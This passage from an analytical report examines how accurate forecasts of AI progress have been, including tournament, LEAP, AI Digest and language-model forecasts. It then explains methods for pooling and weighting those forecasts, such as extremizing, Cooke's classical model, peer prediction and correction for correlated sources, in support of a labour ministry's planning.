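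That is a large gain for a calculation that takes seconds. But the organisers also scored two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend, and individual forecasters beat neither. There was weak evidence that the group median beat the no-change rule, and it did not beat the trend rule. The choice of questions helped both rules, because many asked about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A group median that can't beat the trend rule may still be useful, but an analyst should calculate the trend first and then check what the median adds.

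Superforecasters and subject experts in the tournament scored almost the same. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at roughly the 3rd percentile.

Superforecasters and experts seem to have tied partly because their errors on different topics cancelled out. Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. On AI, the superforecasters were further off, because both groups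 expected too little progress and the superforecasters expected less than the experts.

### What pooling did to the AI forecasts

Four of the AI questions had striking results. Three were about scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which it did in July 2025. The first two columns of numbers below show the probability each group had given to what happened. The other columns pool the two groups' probabilities with equal weights.

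| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Logarithmic pool, extremized by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 15% | 14% | 6% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 16% | 14% | 6% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 32% | 31% | 23% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Pool of the two groups' averages | 9.7% | 24.6% | 17% | 16% | 7.5% |

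Pooling forecasts can't remove an error that they all share. Both groups gave each of the four outcomes less than a 50% chance, so no weighted average could have put any of them above 50%. For the Olympiad question, the highest possible weighted average was 8.6%, which required giving the superforecasters no weight.

Extremizing makes the error worse when the combined forecast is on the wrong side of 50%. Going from 16% to 7.5% more than halves the probability given to the actual outcome and worsens the logarithmic score from −1.8 to −2.6. The much stronger extremizing that did so well on the replication data would have cut the linear pool's 17% to 0.3%.

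Extremizing away from a base rate instead of 50% might have helped. If an analyst had decided in 2022 that such leaps in AI ability had a base rate of 5%, the same factor of 1.5 would have raised the pooled forecast from 16% to 26%. But the analyst would have needed a defensible base rate for events with almost no precedent, and choosing 30% would have lowered the forecast, as 50% did.

The median and the linear pool are therefore safer for AI questions than the geopolitical evidence suggests. Extremizing's good reputation comes from geopolitical questions on which crowds were on the right side of 50% about five times in six, but on these four AI questions they were on the wrong side every time.

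### LEAP's forecasts against events

The LEAP panel's forecasts are more recent, so they test whether forecasters had adjusted.

#### Millennium Prize Problems

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public surveyed in August and September 2025. The experts' median forecast was a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Pessimists pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize began. One expert wrote that current AI didn't seem able to do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all." Optimists often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company might be a year and a half away from a solution.

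In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on 20 November that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers and confirmed it the next day.

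LEAP's question has not resolved, though, because a solution counts only once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, accepts it, as Dan Mayland explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The institute waits at least two years after publication and also requires general acceptance among mathematicians. It took seven years to accept the one earlier solution.

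This rule makes the forecasts harder to judge than they look:

- **By 2027.** A "yes" would have needed a published solution by the end of 2025. The answer will be "no", and the median of 10% will earn a good Brier score of 0.01, even though AI had solved a problem by then.
- **By 2030.** A "yes" needs publication by the end of 2028 and quick acceptance. That is possible, but a delay as long as the earlier one would push the date well past 2030.
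- **By 2040.** A "yes" is now nearly certain. The median expert had left a 40% chance of "no".

The 2040 forecast is the clearest miss. The experts gave a 40% chance that fifteen years would not be enough, but the mathematical part took about one year.

Mayland gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He had read the institute's rules, so he could nearly rule out 2027, and he took the DeepMind statement seriously, which raised his probabilities for 2030 and 2040. He did better than the median on the earliest and latest dates because he treated the mathematics and the paperwork as separate questions.

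Forecasts without a two-year rule missed by more. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The Metaculus question *When will AI solve a Millennium problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. The question requires an AI "operating independently" and a peer-reviewed publication, so a proof that a mathematician found with Claude may not qualify.

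#### Programming problems

LEAP asked its panel to forecast the best AI score on the hardest subset of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The panel answered between 20 November and 20 December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

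A reader pointed out that the hard subset has only 15 problems, so each is worth almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, three different problems in total. A score of 33% on 15 problems has a standard error of about 12 points, so part of the jump could be luck. However, Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, or eight of the 15, and luck is a poor explanation for a gap between 14% and 53%.

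#### The length of tasks

LEAP's experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest software task that AI would complete by the end of 2026. A new model almost reached that length before the survey closed. Todd had forecast about six hours, with a range of five to nine, and thinks that prediction is on track.

The same panel also forecast when AI would manage eight-hour tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts' median was 2030, the superforecasters' 2028 and the public's 2037. The experts' 2030 median doesn't fit well with their median of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026. Going from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours eight months later means doubling about every seven months, while going from 3.4 hours to eight by the end of 2030 means doubling about every three years. So the experts roughly continued the trend for eight months and then assumed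 that progress would slow to about a fifth of that pace. There may be good reasons to expect a slowdown, but because this one starts just as the short-range forecast ends, it looks like the result of caution rather than a theory of why progress would slow. If Todd's figure of six hours proves right and the pace holds, AI will reach eight hours in spring 2027.

An analyst can check any source that publishes both short-range and long-range forecasts by calculating the growth rate each one implies and asking what is supposed to happen in between.

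### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd's review of the 18 months to October 2026, which includes his own forecasts, found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. When a company leader said something would happen in six months, a good guess was that it would take six to 18 months.

The misses go beyond tests of ability:

- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The companies reached $100 billion by July.
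- Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The figure was 5.7%.
- *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Overall, events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of the period. Its timeline was the path its writers thought most likely, and their median forecast was later.

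Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often forecast halfway between that trend and the older, slower one, but the fast trend continued. He also thought about test scores in percentage points, although early on a steady trend tends to double them, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

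Todd's review has weaknesses as evidence because he chose which forecasts to include and compared medians with outcomes instead of calculating proper scores. Scoring forecasts before their target date also biases the result. A forecast for December 2026 that is too low can be proved wrong in July, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until December. Anyone who scores such forecasts in October will therefore find more underestimates than overestimates, even if the forecasters were unbiased. For instance, Todd's own median of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high. This timing can explain some of the underestimates, though hardly a four-year miss on FrontierMath.

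A survey with a fixed end date avoids the timing problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people who, roughly a year ahead, answered questions from the website AI Digest about the end of 2025.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
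| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

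This crowd's forecasts were close on most of the tests, with some too high and others too low. The crowd also put the chances that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating in three areas at 60%, 30% and 65%, and OpenAI raised all three. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time, but three questions are too few to conclude much.

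The comparison with LEAP counts against ranking sources by credentials. AI Digest recruited its respondents through social media and a newsletter. Most had worked in AI for five years or less, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right. Todd, who was more bullish than most on LEAP, gave a lower forecast for a year later. Adding the AI Digest respondents to a pool of AI forecasts in 2025 would have improved its accuracy far more than changing the formula used to combine the forecasts.

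In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference was not significant. The survey therefore gives no reason to treat early dates as a sign of skill.

Researchers' forecasts have not always been too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 2016 survey of AI researchers, in which 352 people predicted dates for 32 milestones, and concluded six years later that their forecasts had been about right overall. An analyst who moves every forecast earlier because of what happened in 2025 and 2026 is assuming that researchers will keep predicting progress too late.

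### Whether the surprises count separately

A sceptic could count all these misses as a single error. If AI research speeds up, scores in mathematics, reading and programming rise together, so a forecaster who misjudges the speed is wrong on every question.

The objection has a lot of force for the 2022 tournament. If the four AI outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' chance of all four happening would have been 9.3% × 7.2% × 20.1% × 2.3%, or about 1 in 32,000. That would be devastating. If the outcomes were nearly the same event, the chance could have been as high as the smallest of the four, 2.3%, or 1 in 43. That is embarrassing, but good forecasters will sometimes have such luck. A standard formula shows how quickly correlated questions lose value:

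effective number of questions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the errors on four questions have a correlation of 0.8, which is a guess, the four questions give about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones.

The objection is weaker against the record as a whole, because the misses came one after another. By September 2025, the tournament's organisers had published their finding that forecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress. Two months later LEAP's experts underestimated progress in programming, and the following spring they underestimated the length of tasks AI could complete. Each time, they could see the previous result. Forecasters who had just been unlucky in 2022 should have missed in both directions afterwards. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected his two mistakes and that his forecasts improved, so the error can be fixed.

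A second part of the objection is that test scores are a poor guide to slower variables such as employment. The evidence mostly supports this. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or jobs by now, and there has been none. The AI Digest crowd overestimated public worry about technology, and the 2022 tournament's participants overestimated how fast new climate technology would spread. The main exception is revenue, which depends on customers as well as on what AI can do. Forecasters underestimated it by almost half.

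Forecasts of "no large effect yet" were also easy to get right, because predicting no change over two years works for nearly any national statistic, as the mechanical rules showed in the 2022 tournament. An analyst can infer little from this success about the accuracy of employment forecasts for 2035.

For the labour ministry, this means treating its two main inputs differently. When AI can do most office work is a question of ability, and recent pooled forecasts of AI abilities have predicted dates that were too late. How many people will need retraining depends on how quickly employers change, and past forecasts of that show no such bias.

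It is much harder to say how far to move the first forecast. Todd expected FrontierMath scores to take four to five years to reach the high nineties, but they came close in 13 months, roughly four or five times faster. Dividing the 24 years to LEAP's AGI median of 2050 by the same factor would give a date around 2031. Nothing in the record shows that an error in forecasting a mathematics test carries over to forecasts for every non-physical occupation. But the error does give the ministry a reason to check whether its plans would still work if the pooled date turned out to be many years too late.

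## How much weight to give each source

Equal weighting requires no data, and the earlier evidence shows that it is hard to beat. An analyst can still weight sources unequally based on how well each has forecast in the past, how well its forecasters predict one another's answers, how much a judge trusts it, and how much it overlaps with other sources. Overlap probably matters most for AI forecasts.

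### The classical model, step by step

Cooke's *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* describes the classical model, the best-known way to turn past performance into weights. Analysts have applied this four-step method to volcanic eruptions, sea-level rise and the spread of invasive carp.

1. **Calibration questions.** The analyst asks each expert about 10 to 15 quantities whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn, and the experts don't. The labour ministry might ask what share of firms paid for AI tools last quarter, just before the statistics office publishes the figure. For each quantity the expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile.
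2. **Statistical accuracy.** The three quantiles create four intervals. If the expert's quantiles are right, 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. The analyst compares these expected shares p with the observed shares s by calculating 2N × Σ s ln(s / p), where N is the number of questions. For an expert with correct quantiles, this figure roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The accuracy score is the probability of a figure at least that large, so it is near 1 for a good match and near 0 for a poor one.
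3. **Informativeness.** This score measures how concentrated the expert's ranges are, compared with a flat distribution over the span of everyone's answers. Doubling it corresponds roughly to halving the distance between the 5% and 95% quantiles.
4. **Cutoff and weights.** Experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight. The others get weights proportional to accuracy × informativeness, and the analyst combines their distributions with a linear pool. The cutoff ensures that, in the long run, experts score best by reporting what they believe.

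Suppose three experts answer ten calibration questions and the cutoff is 0.05:

| Expert | True values in each interval, lowest to highest | Accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 75% |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0% |
| C | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 25% |

For A, the figure in the second step is 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.89 + 0.4 ln 0.89 + 0.1 ln 2) ≈ 0.89. B's ranges are about half as wide as A's, but six of the ten true values fell outside them, when only one should have. B's narrow ranges can't make up for these misses, because accuracy scores vary far more than informativeness scores do. In a typical study, the best expert's accuracy score is at least 10,000 times the worst expert's.

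With only ten questions, one result can change the weights a lot. If one true value had fallen below A's 5% quantile instead of in the upper middle interval, A's accuracy would have dropped to 0.31 and A's weight from 75% to 53%.

B's overconfidence is typical. Cooke finds that only 140 of the 530 experts in 49 studies since 2006 reached an accuracy score of 0.05, the conventional threshold for a statistical test.

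### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

Hemming, Hanea and colleagues report in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* that performance weights beat equal weights in 76 of 78 studies. But those comparisons used the same calibration questions to set the weights and to score the result. If ten people guess coin tosses, a pool that follows the luckiest of them will beat the plain average on those tosses but have no advantage on later ones.

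In 2008 Robert Clemen tested whether weighting experts by their performance on calibration questions beats weighting them equally. He left out the questions one at a time, set the weights on the rest, and found no reliable advantage on the questions he had left out. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke replied with 33 newer studies, setting the weights on 80% of the questions and scoring the pooled forecast on the remaining 20%. Performance weights had the better overall score for statistical accuracy and informativeness in 26 of the 33. They scored better because their distributions were about twice as informative as those from equal weights, although their statistical accuracy was about a quarter lower.

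Narrowing the range helps an engineer who needs a usable range for a pipe's failure rate, but its value is doubtful for AI forecasts. The serious mistake there so far has been to give too little probability to fast progress, and a method that narrows the range could make that mistake worse.

Hemming and colleagues tried the classical model on 58 people's predictions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey would find. They concluded that performance weights can improve a pool but that nobody can count on it in advance. They advise calculating the pool with and without performance weights and choosing the version that does better on the calibration questions, which is sensible when a study has enough of them.

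The ministry's main difficulty is that it can't ask the Metaculus crowd or the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 to answer its calibration questions. LEAP's organisers could come closest to measuring calibration, because the same people forecast many AI quantities that resolve within a year or two. The ministry would then need to know whether forecasters who are accurate over one year are also likely to be accurate about 2050.

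### Track records and long-run forecasts about AI

The 2022 tournament offers the most direct test of weighting forecasters by track record. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into quarters by accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and those estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Weighting participants this way would therefore have changed the long-run estimates very little.

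This is weak evidence that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions. Thirty-eight questions, many of them about events that rarely happen, measure skill badly, and a bad measure hides a real correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill)

If that share were a quarter, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as 0.1, and a sample of 169 people is too small to distinguish that from zero. The questions that resolve in 2030 will help, since they test forecasts made eight years ahead. Until then, a good record on short-range questions doesn't show whose forecasts for 2100 deserve more weight.

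For nearer-term questions about what AI can do, the track record is more useful, but the weights depend heavily on which questions the analyst counts. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, which supports equal weights. On the four questions about AI progress, the experts gave the actual outcomes about 2.8 times as much probability, on average, as the superforecasters did. An analyst who started with equal trust in the two groups would now give the experts 74% of the weight if the four outcomes count as one piece of evidence, and 98% if they are independent.

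The four outcomes were far from independent, so a figure near 74% is more defensible for the ministry's question, which is also about AI ability. The same weights would be hard to justify for a forecast of employment or extinction.

### Asking forecasters what others will say

Peer prediction scores people without waiting for an outcome, by using their predictions of one another's answers. The best-known version is the "surprisingly popular" method, which Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published in 2017. Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect most people to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than the group predicted, so the method picks it even if most people say yes.

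The ministry's question illustrates why this works. Suppose that if AI is on course to do most office work by 2030, 40% of experts will have seen convincing signs of it, and that if it isn't, 10% will have seen misleading ones. All the experts know these proportions and start at even odds.

- An expert who has seen the signs puts the chance at 80%, votes yes and expects 34% of the others to do the same.
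- An expert who hasn't puts it at 40%, votes no and expects 22% to vote yes.

If AI is on course, 40% vote yes and "no" wins. But on average, people predict that only 27% will vote yes, so "yes" is surprisingly popular. The method gets the right answer because each prediction is a blend of 40% and 10%, so the average prediction is always below the true share of 40%.

The method fails when people misjudge how others will vote. Suppose the experts who vote no believe that enthusiasm for AI is everywhere, and predict that 50% will vote yes. The average prediction rises to 44%, "no" becomes surprisingly popular, and the method picks the wrong answer although nobody's evidence about AI has changed. This is a serious danger because people in this field often have opinions about each other's hype or complacency. The method also needs a minority that already has the right evidence, as with the capital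 of Pennsylvania, but perhaps nobody has such evidence about what AI will be able to do in 2040.

LEAP has collected only part of the data the method requires, because its panelists predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose the "rapid" scenario but didn't vote themselves.

A related technique, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for predicting others' forecasts. The 2022 tournament used it as an incentive on its longest-range questions. A comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that the participants who did best at this also gave the lowest probabilities to AI risk, so weighting by reciprocal scores would lower the pooled risk estimate. It is unclear whether those scores track accuracy. Sceptics may have scored well because most of the group were sceptics, which made the others' forecasts easier for them to guess. Since accuracy on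 resolved questions showed no such link to views on risk, reciprocal scores are a poor basis for weights here.

### A judge's stated trust

The simplest approach is for the official or an adviser to state how much weight each source deserves. This is quick, and it can reflect things that no score measures, such as how closely the question a source addresses matches the ministry's.

It is also easy to do badly. Hemming and colleagues note that the best forecaster in a group can rarely be picked out by age, experience or reputation among colleagues, which are the first things most judges look at. An analyst can run two checks on stated weights:

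- **Swap the forecasts.** Ask the judge whether the weights would stay the same if the source that gives 5% had given 60%, and the other way round. If they would change, the judge is weighting conclusions and not sources.
- **State the weight as a probability.** When the sources are rival theories, a weight of 70% means a 70% chance that this theory is the right one. Judges who are happy to "lean towards" a source often hesitate to say that.

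New evidence should then move the weights, as it did for the tournament's two groups.

### Sources that repeat one another

If n sources have errors of similar size with an average correlation of r, the variance of their average error is (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n times the variance of a single source's error. The effective number of sources is therefore n / (1 + (n − 1) × r), the same formula used earlier for correlated questions. Five sources with r = 0.6 count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent sources. Adding more sources with the same correlation barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 / r, which here is about 1.7.

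The 0.6 is a guess, since a measurement would need many resolved questions that all five sources had answered. Individual human forecasters in a crowd typically have error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, according to Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. The main sources of AI forecasts are probably more closely related than that, because of several overlaps:

- Superforecasters sit on LEAP's panel, as Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes, so a pool of "LEAP" and "superforecasters" may count the same people twice.
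- Metaculus users read the same model-based reports that the analyst is about to add as separate sources.
- LEAP's panelists cite company leaders, as the optimists about the Millennium Problems did.
- Independent forecasters defer to one another, and the AGI Timelines Dashboard already contains Metaculus.

Suppose the ministry has its three sources at 5%, 20% and 60%, and then finds two more forecasters who also say 60%. Weighting all five equally raises the linear pool from 28% to 41%. But if the three who say 60% read and defer to one another, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, together they count as about 1.15 sources, and the pool rises only to 30%.

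Overlap also affects which source is worth adding. Suppose a source's errors have a variance of 1. Averaging it with an equally accurate source cuts the variance to only 0.95 if the errors of the two have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging it with a less accurate source, whose errors have a variance of 1.5 but are independent, cuts the variance to 0.625. So an official with time to read one more report should pick one by people who reached a different view independently, even if their record is somewhat weaker.

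### Selection and incentives

Every source has some reason to lean one way, and it is tempting to apply this only to the sources one dislikes.

| Source | Reason for more weight | Reason for less weight | Recent record on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys and panels | Knowledge from several fields | Few of those invited take part, and they may be the ones most interested in AI | Too slow on most tests of ability |
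| Platform users | They can update daily, and accuracy earns points | Unusually keen on AI | Mixed; a similar self-selected crowd was close on most 2025 tests |
| Company leaders | They see unreleased systems | They sell products and raise money | Slightly too fast |
| Superforecasters | Proven skill, and little stake in AI | Distant from the field; most of their record is on short-range geopolitics | Too slow, by more than the experts |

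On that record, company leaders' forecasts deserve more weight than superforecasters', despite the leaders' commercial interest, at least on questions about what AI will be able to do soon. That interest suggests which direction their forecasts might be wrong in, but the size of the error can only be measured by comparing the forecasts with outcomes.

Similarly, low participation in LEAP and in the economists' survey matters only to the extent that the people who declined would have answered differently.

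When a source has a known bias, correcting its forecast is better than reducing its weight. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promise takes one to three times as long as they say. If a leader predicted in December 2026 that something would take two years, the corrected forecast would range from the end of 2028 to the end of 2032. The rule may not hold over longer periods, but it does address the error. Halving the leader's weight only moves the combined forecast towards the other sources, including those biased in the opposite direction.

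### Forecasts from language models

Language models are the newest candidates for a place in the pool, and they have improved quickly. In Metaculus's FutureEval contests, the bots' narrow defeat by professional forecasters in summer 2026 followed much larger ones. Wilson gives the bot team's average score per question, where zero would mean a draw:

| Contest | Bots against professionals |
|---|---|
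| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The spring gap, like the summer one, is too small to distinguish from chance. The best individual professionals are still ahead; in the summer, four of them beat every bot.

ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores AI systems' forecasts of future events, supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The institute also warned that the superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, and that its extrapolation from then becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not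 So Fast* criticized the comparison for the same reasons, and added that those superforecasters had worked largely alone, although they normally work in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, but both points are fair.

For a pool, though, the important question is what the models add to sources already in it. ForecastBench takes half its questions from prediction platforms and shows forecasters the platform's current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 entries with that price. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. The benchmark's scale runs from 0 to 100, and Epoch AI explains that 50 is an uninformed guess. On the platform questions the scores were:

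- 51.5 for the benchmark's own baseline models when they didn't see the price
- 68.1 for the same models when they did
- 70.9 for anyone who simply copied the price
- 75.6 for the superforecasters
- 76.6 for Cassi's system

So the typical model would have done better by copying the market price, and only the superforecasters and Cassi's system came close to showing that they added anything. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a forecasting company, bases the conclusion in its title on 25 rounds of ForecastBench.

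A model with web access will quickly find the Metaculus median for the date of general AI. An analyst who adds the model's forecast to a pool that already includes Metaculus may mostly be counting Metaculus twice.

AI models tend to make similar errors, so asking several adds less information than their number suggests. Spiro gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three also put too much probability on "yes". These older models had no news search, so newer systems' errors might be less similar.

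Newer evidence suggests that many still are. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tried every way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions, with at most three from any one model. The best combination used two forecasts from a model the researchers had trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where a perfect forecaster scores 100, though Grok 4 ranked only third on its own. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because the remaining models made up for their absence.

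The researchers chose the best of 101 teams and scored it on the same questions, which is the problem Clemen found in the classical model. But their explanation is the one to expect from the variance example above, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review of the field, draws the same lesson from other studies.

Larger teams of bots don't always score better. In the spring 2026 contest, Metaculus found that the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals and that teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Teams of 30 or more did clearly worse.

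Another risk is that human forecasts will come to resemble the models' as more forecasters consult AI. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT came out. The crowd moved towards the models' answers, but no more than would be expected if it were just moving towards the truth. The test was too small to rule out a modest effect, and it covered only the first months of public use.

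Language models together deserve at most the weight of one source in the ministry's pool, and less if the pool already includes Metaculus. They are more useful for checking that the ministry's own forecasts are consistent, or for forecasting hundreds of small questions that no panel has time to answer. As with the superforecasters, their skill on questions that resolve within months may not extend to 2040, and no model's forecast for that year has been scored yet.

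### Showing how the answer moves with the weights

None of these grounds picks out one correct set of weights, so the analyst should present several. A workable rule is to start from equal weights, write down a reason and a size for each departure before calculating any result, and then report the pool under every set that a reasonable critic could defend. For the ministry's three sources, that might look like this:

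| Reason for the weights | Weight on 5% | Weight on 20% | Weight on 60% | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No good reason to depart from equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% | 28% |
| The first two sources share most of their panelists | 25% | 25% | 50% | 36% |
| The third source has a commercial interest | 40% | 40% | 20% | 22% |
| The third source did best on recent AI questions, and the first did worst | 20% | 30% | 50% | 37% |

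The ministry can then say "28%, and between 22% and 37% under other defensible weights". This range reflects only the choice of weights, so if all three sources share an error, the right answer may lie well outside it.

The analyst should also calculate the weight at which the advice would change. Suppose the ministry would start a retraining programme if the probability were above 30%. If the other two sources share the remaining weight equally, the pooled probability exceeds 30% when the third source gets more than 37% of the weight. The officials then only need to decide whether they trust that source slightly more than either of the other two.

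## Adding forecasts that come from models

Suppose the labour ministry finds a model-based report that gives a 70% chance of AI doing most office work by 2030. Adding that 70% to the pool as a fourth source would be a mistake, because it holds only if the model's structure is right, and because the people already in the pool may have read the report. An analyst can write the condition down:

probability = s × m + (1 − s) × h

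The combined forecast is s × m + (1 − s) × h, where m is the model's output, s is the chance that the model's structure is roughly right, and h is the forecast the analyst would give if it were wrong. With m = 70%, s = 40% and h = 20%, the combined forecast is 40%.

A model's published range usually covers uncertainty about its inputs and leaves out s. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project ran its model with three sets of inputs. Even the most aggressive set, Daniel Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Lifland and colleagues report that METR's estimates for Anthropic then implied a speed-up of about 1.7 times. They looked for what was wrong with the model instead of attributing the result to chance, and have possible explanations but no firm answer.

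Overlap between models and human forecasts is harder to see. In an early 2023 literature review, Epoch AI calls model outputs "prior-forming" and human forecasts "posterior-forming", because people often have the models' results in mind when they forecast. The review includes both Ajeya Cotra's model and a personal forecast she derived from it, so averaging the two counts one report twice.

### How the main models compute a date

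Cotra's biological anchors report (2020) estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, and when somebody could afford it. The estimates of the computation required are based on biology and range from about 10²⁴ calculations, the low estimate for what a human brain does in a lifetime, to 10⁵², the high estimate for the whole of evolution leading to the human brain. Cotra weights these estimates and combines them into a single probability distribution. When the training becomes affordable depends on hardware prices, spending and the efficiency of algorithms.

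In an invented example, developers can afford 10²⁴ calculations in 2020 and ten times as many every three years, so they reach 10³⁰ in 2038 and 10³⁴ in 2050. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance that 10³⁰ is enough for the AI in question, and a 50% chance that 10³⁴ is enough, would then forecast a 30% chance that it arrives by 2038 and a median arrival date of 2050.

Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors ignore computing requirements. They treat AI research as a series of trials that have all failed so far, and generalise Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after n failures the next trial succeeds with probability 1 / (n + 2). Laplace's rule gives the very first trial a 50% chance, which is absurd for AI research in 1956. Replacing the 50% with a smaller first-trial probability p gives, in the simplest version,

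chance of success within the next m trials = m / (n + m + 1/p − 1)

With one trial a year from 1956, there were 64 failures by 2020. If p is 1/300, the chance of success by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%. Laplace's rule gives 16/81, or about 20%. The answer depends on p, on the start date and on whether a trial is a calendar year or a year of one researcher's work. When trials are calendar years, a decade of rapid progress that falls short of the goal counts the same as a decade of stagnation.

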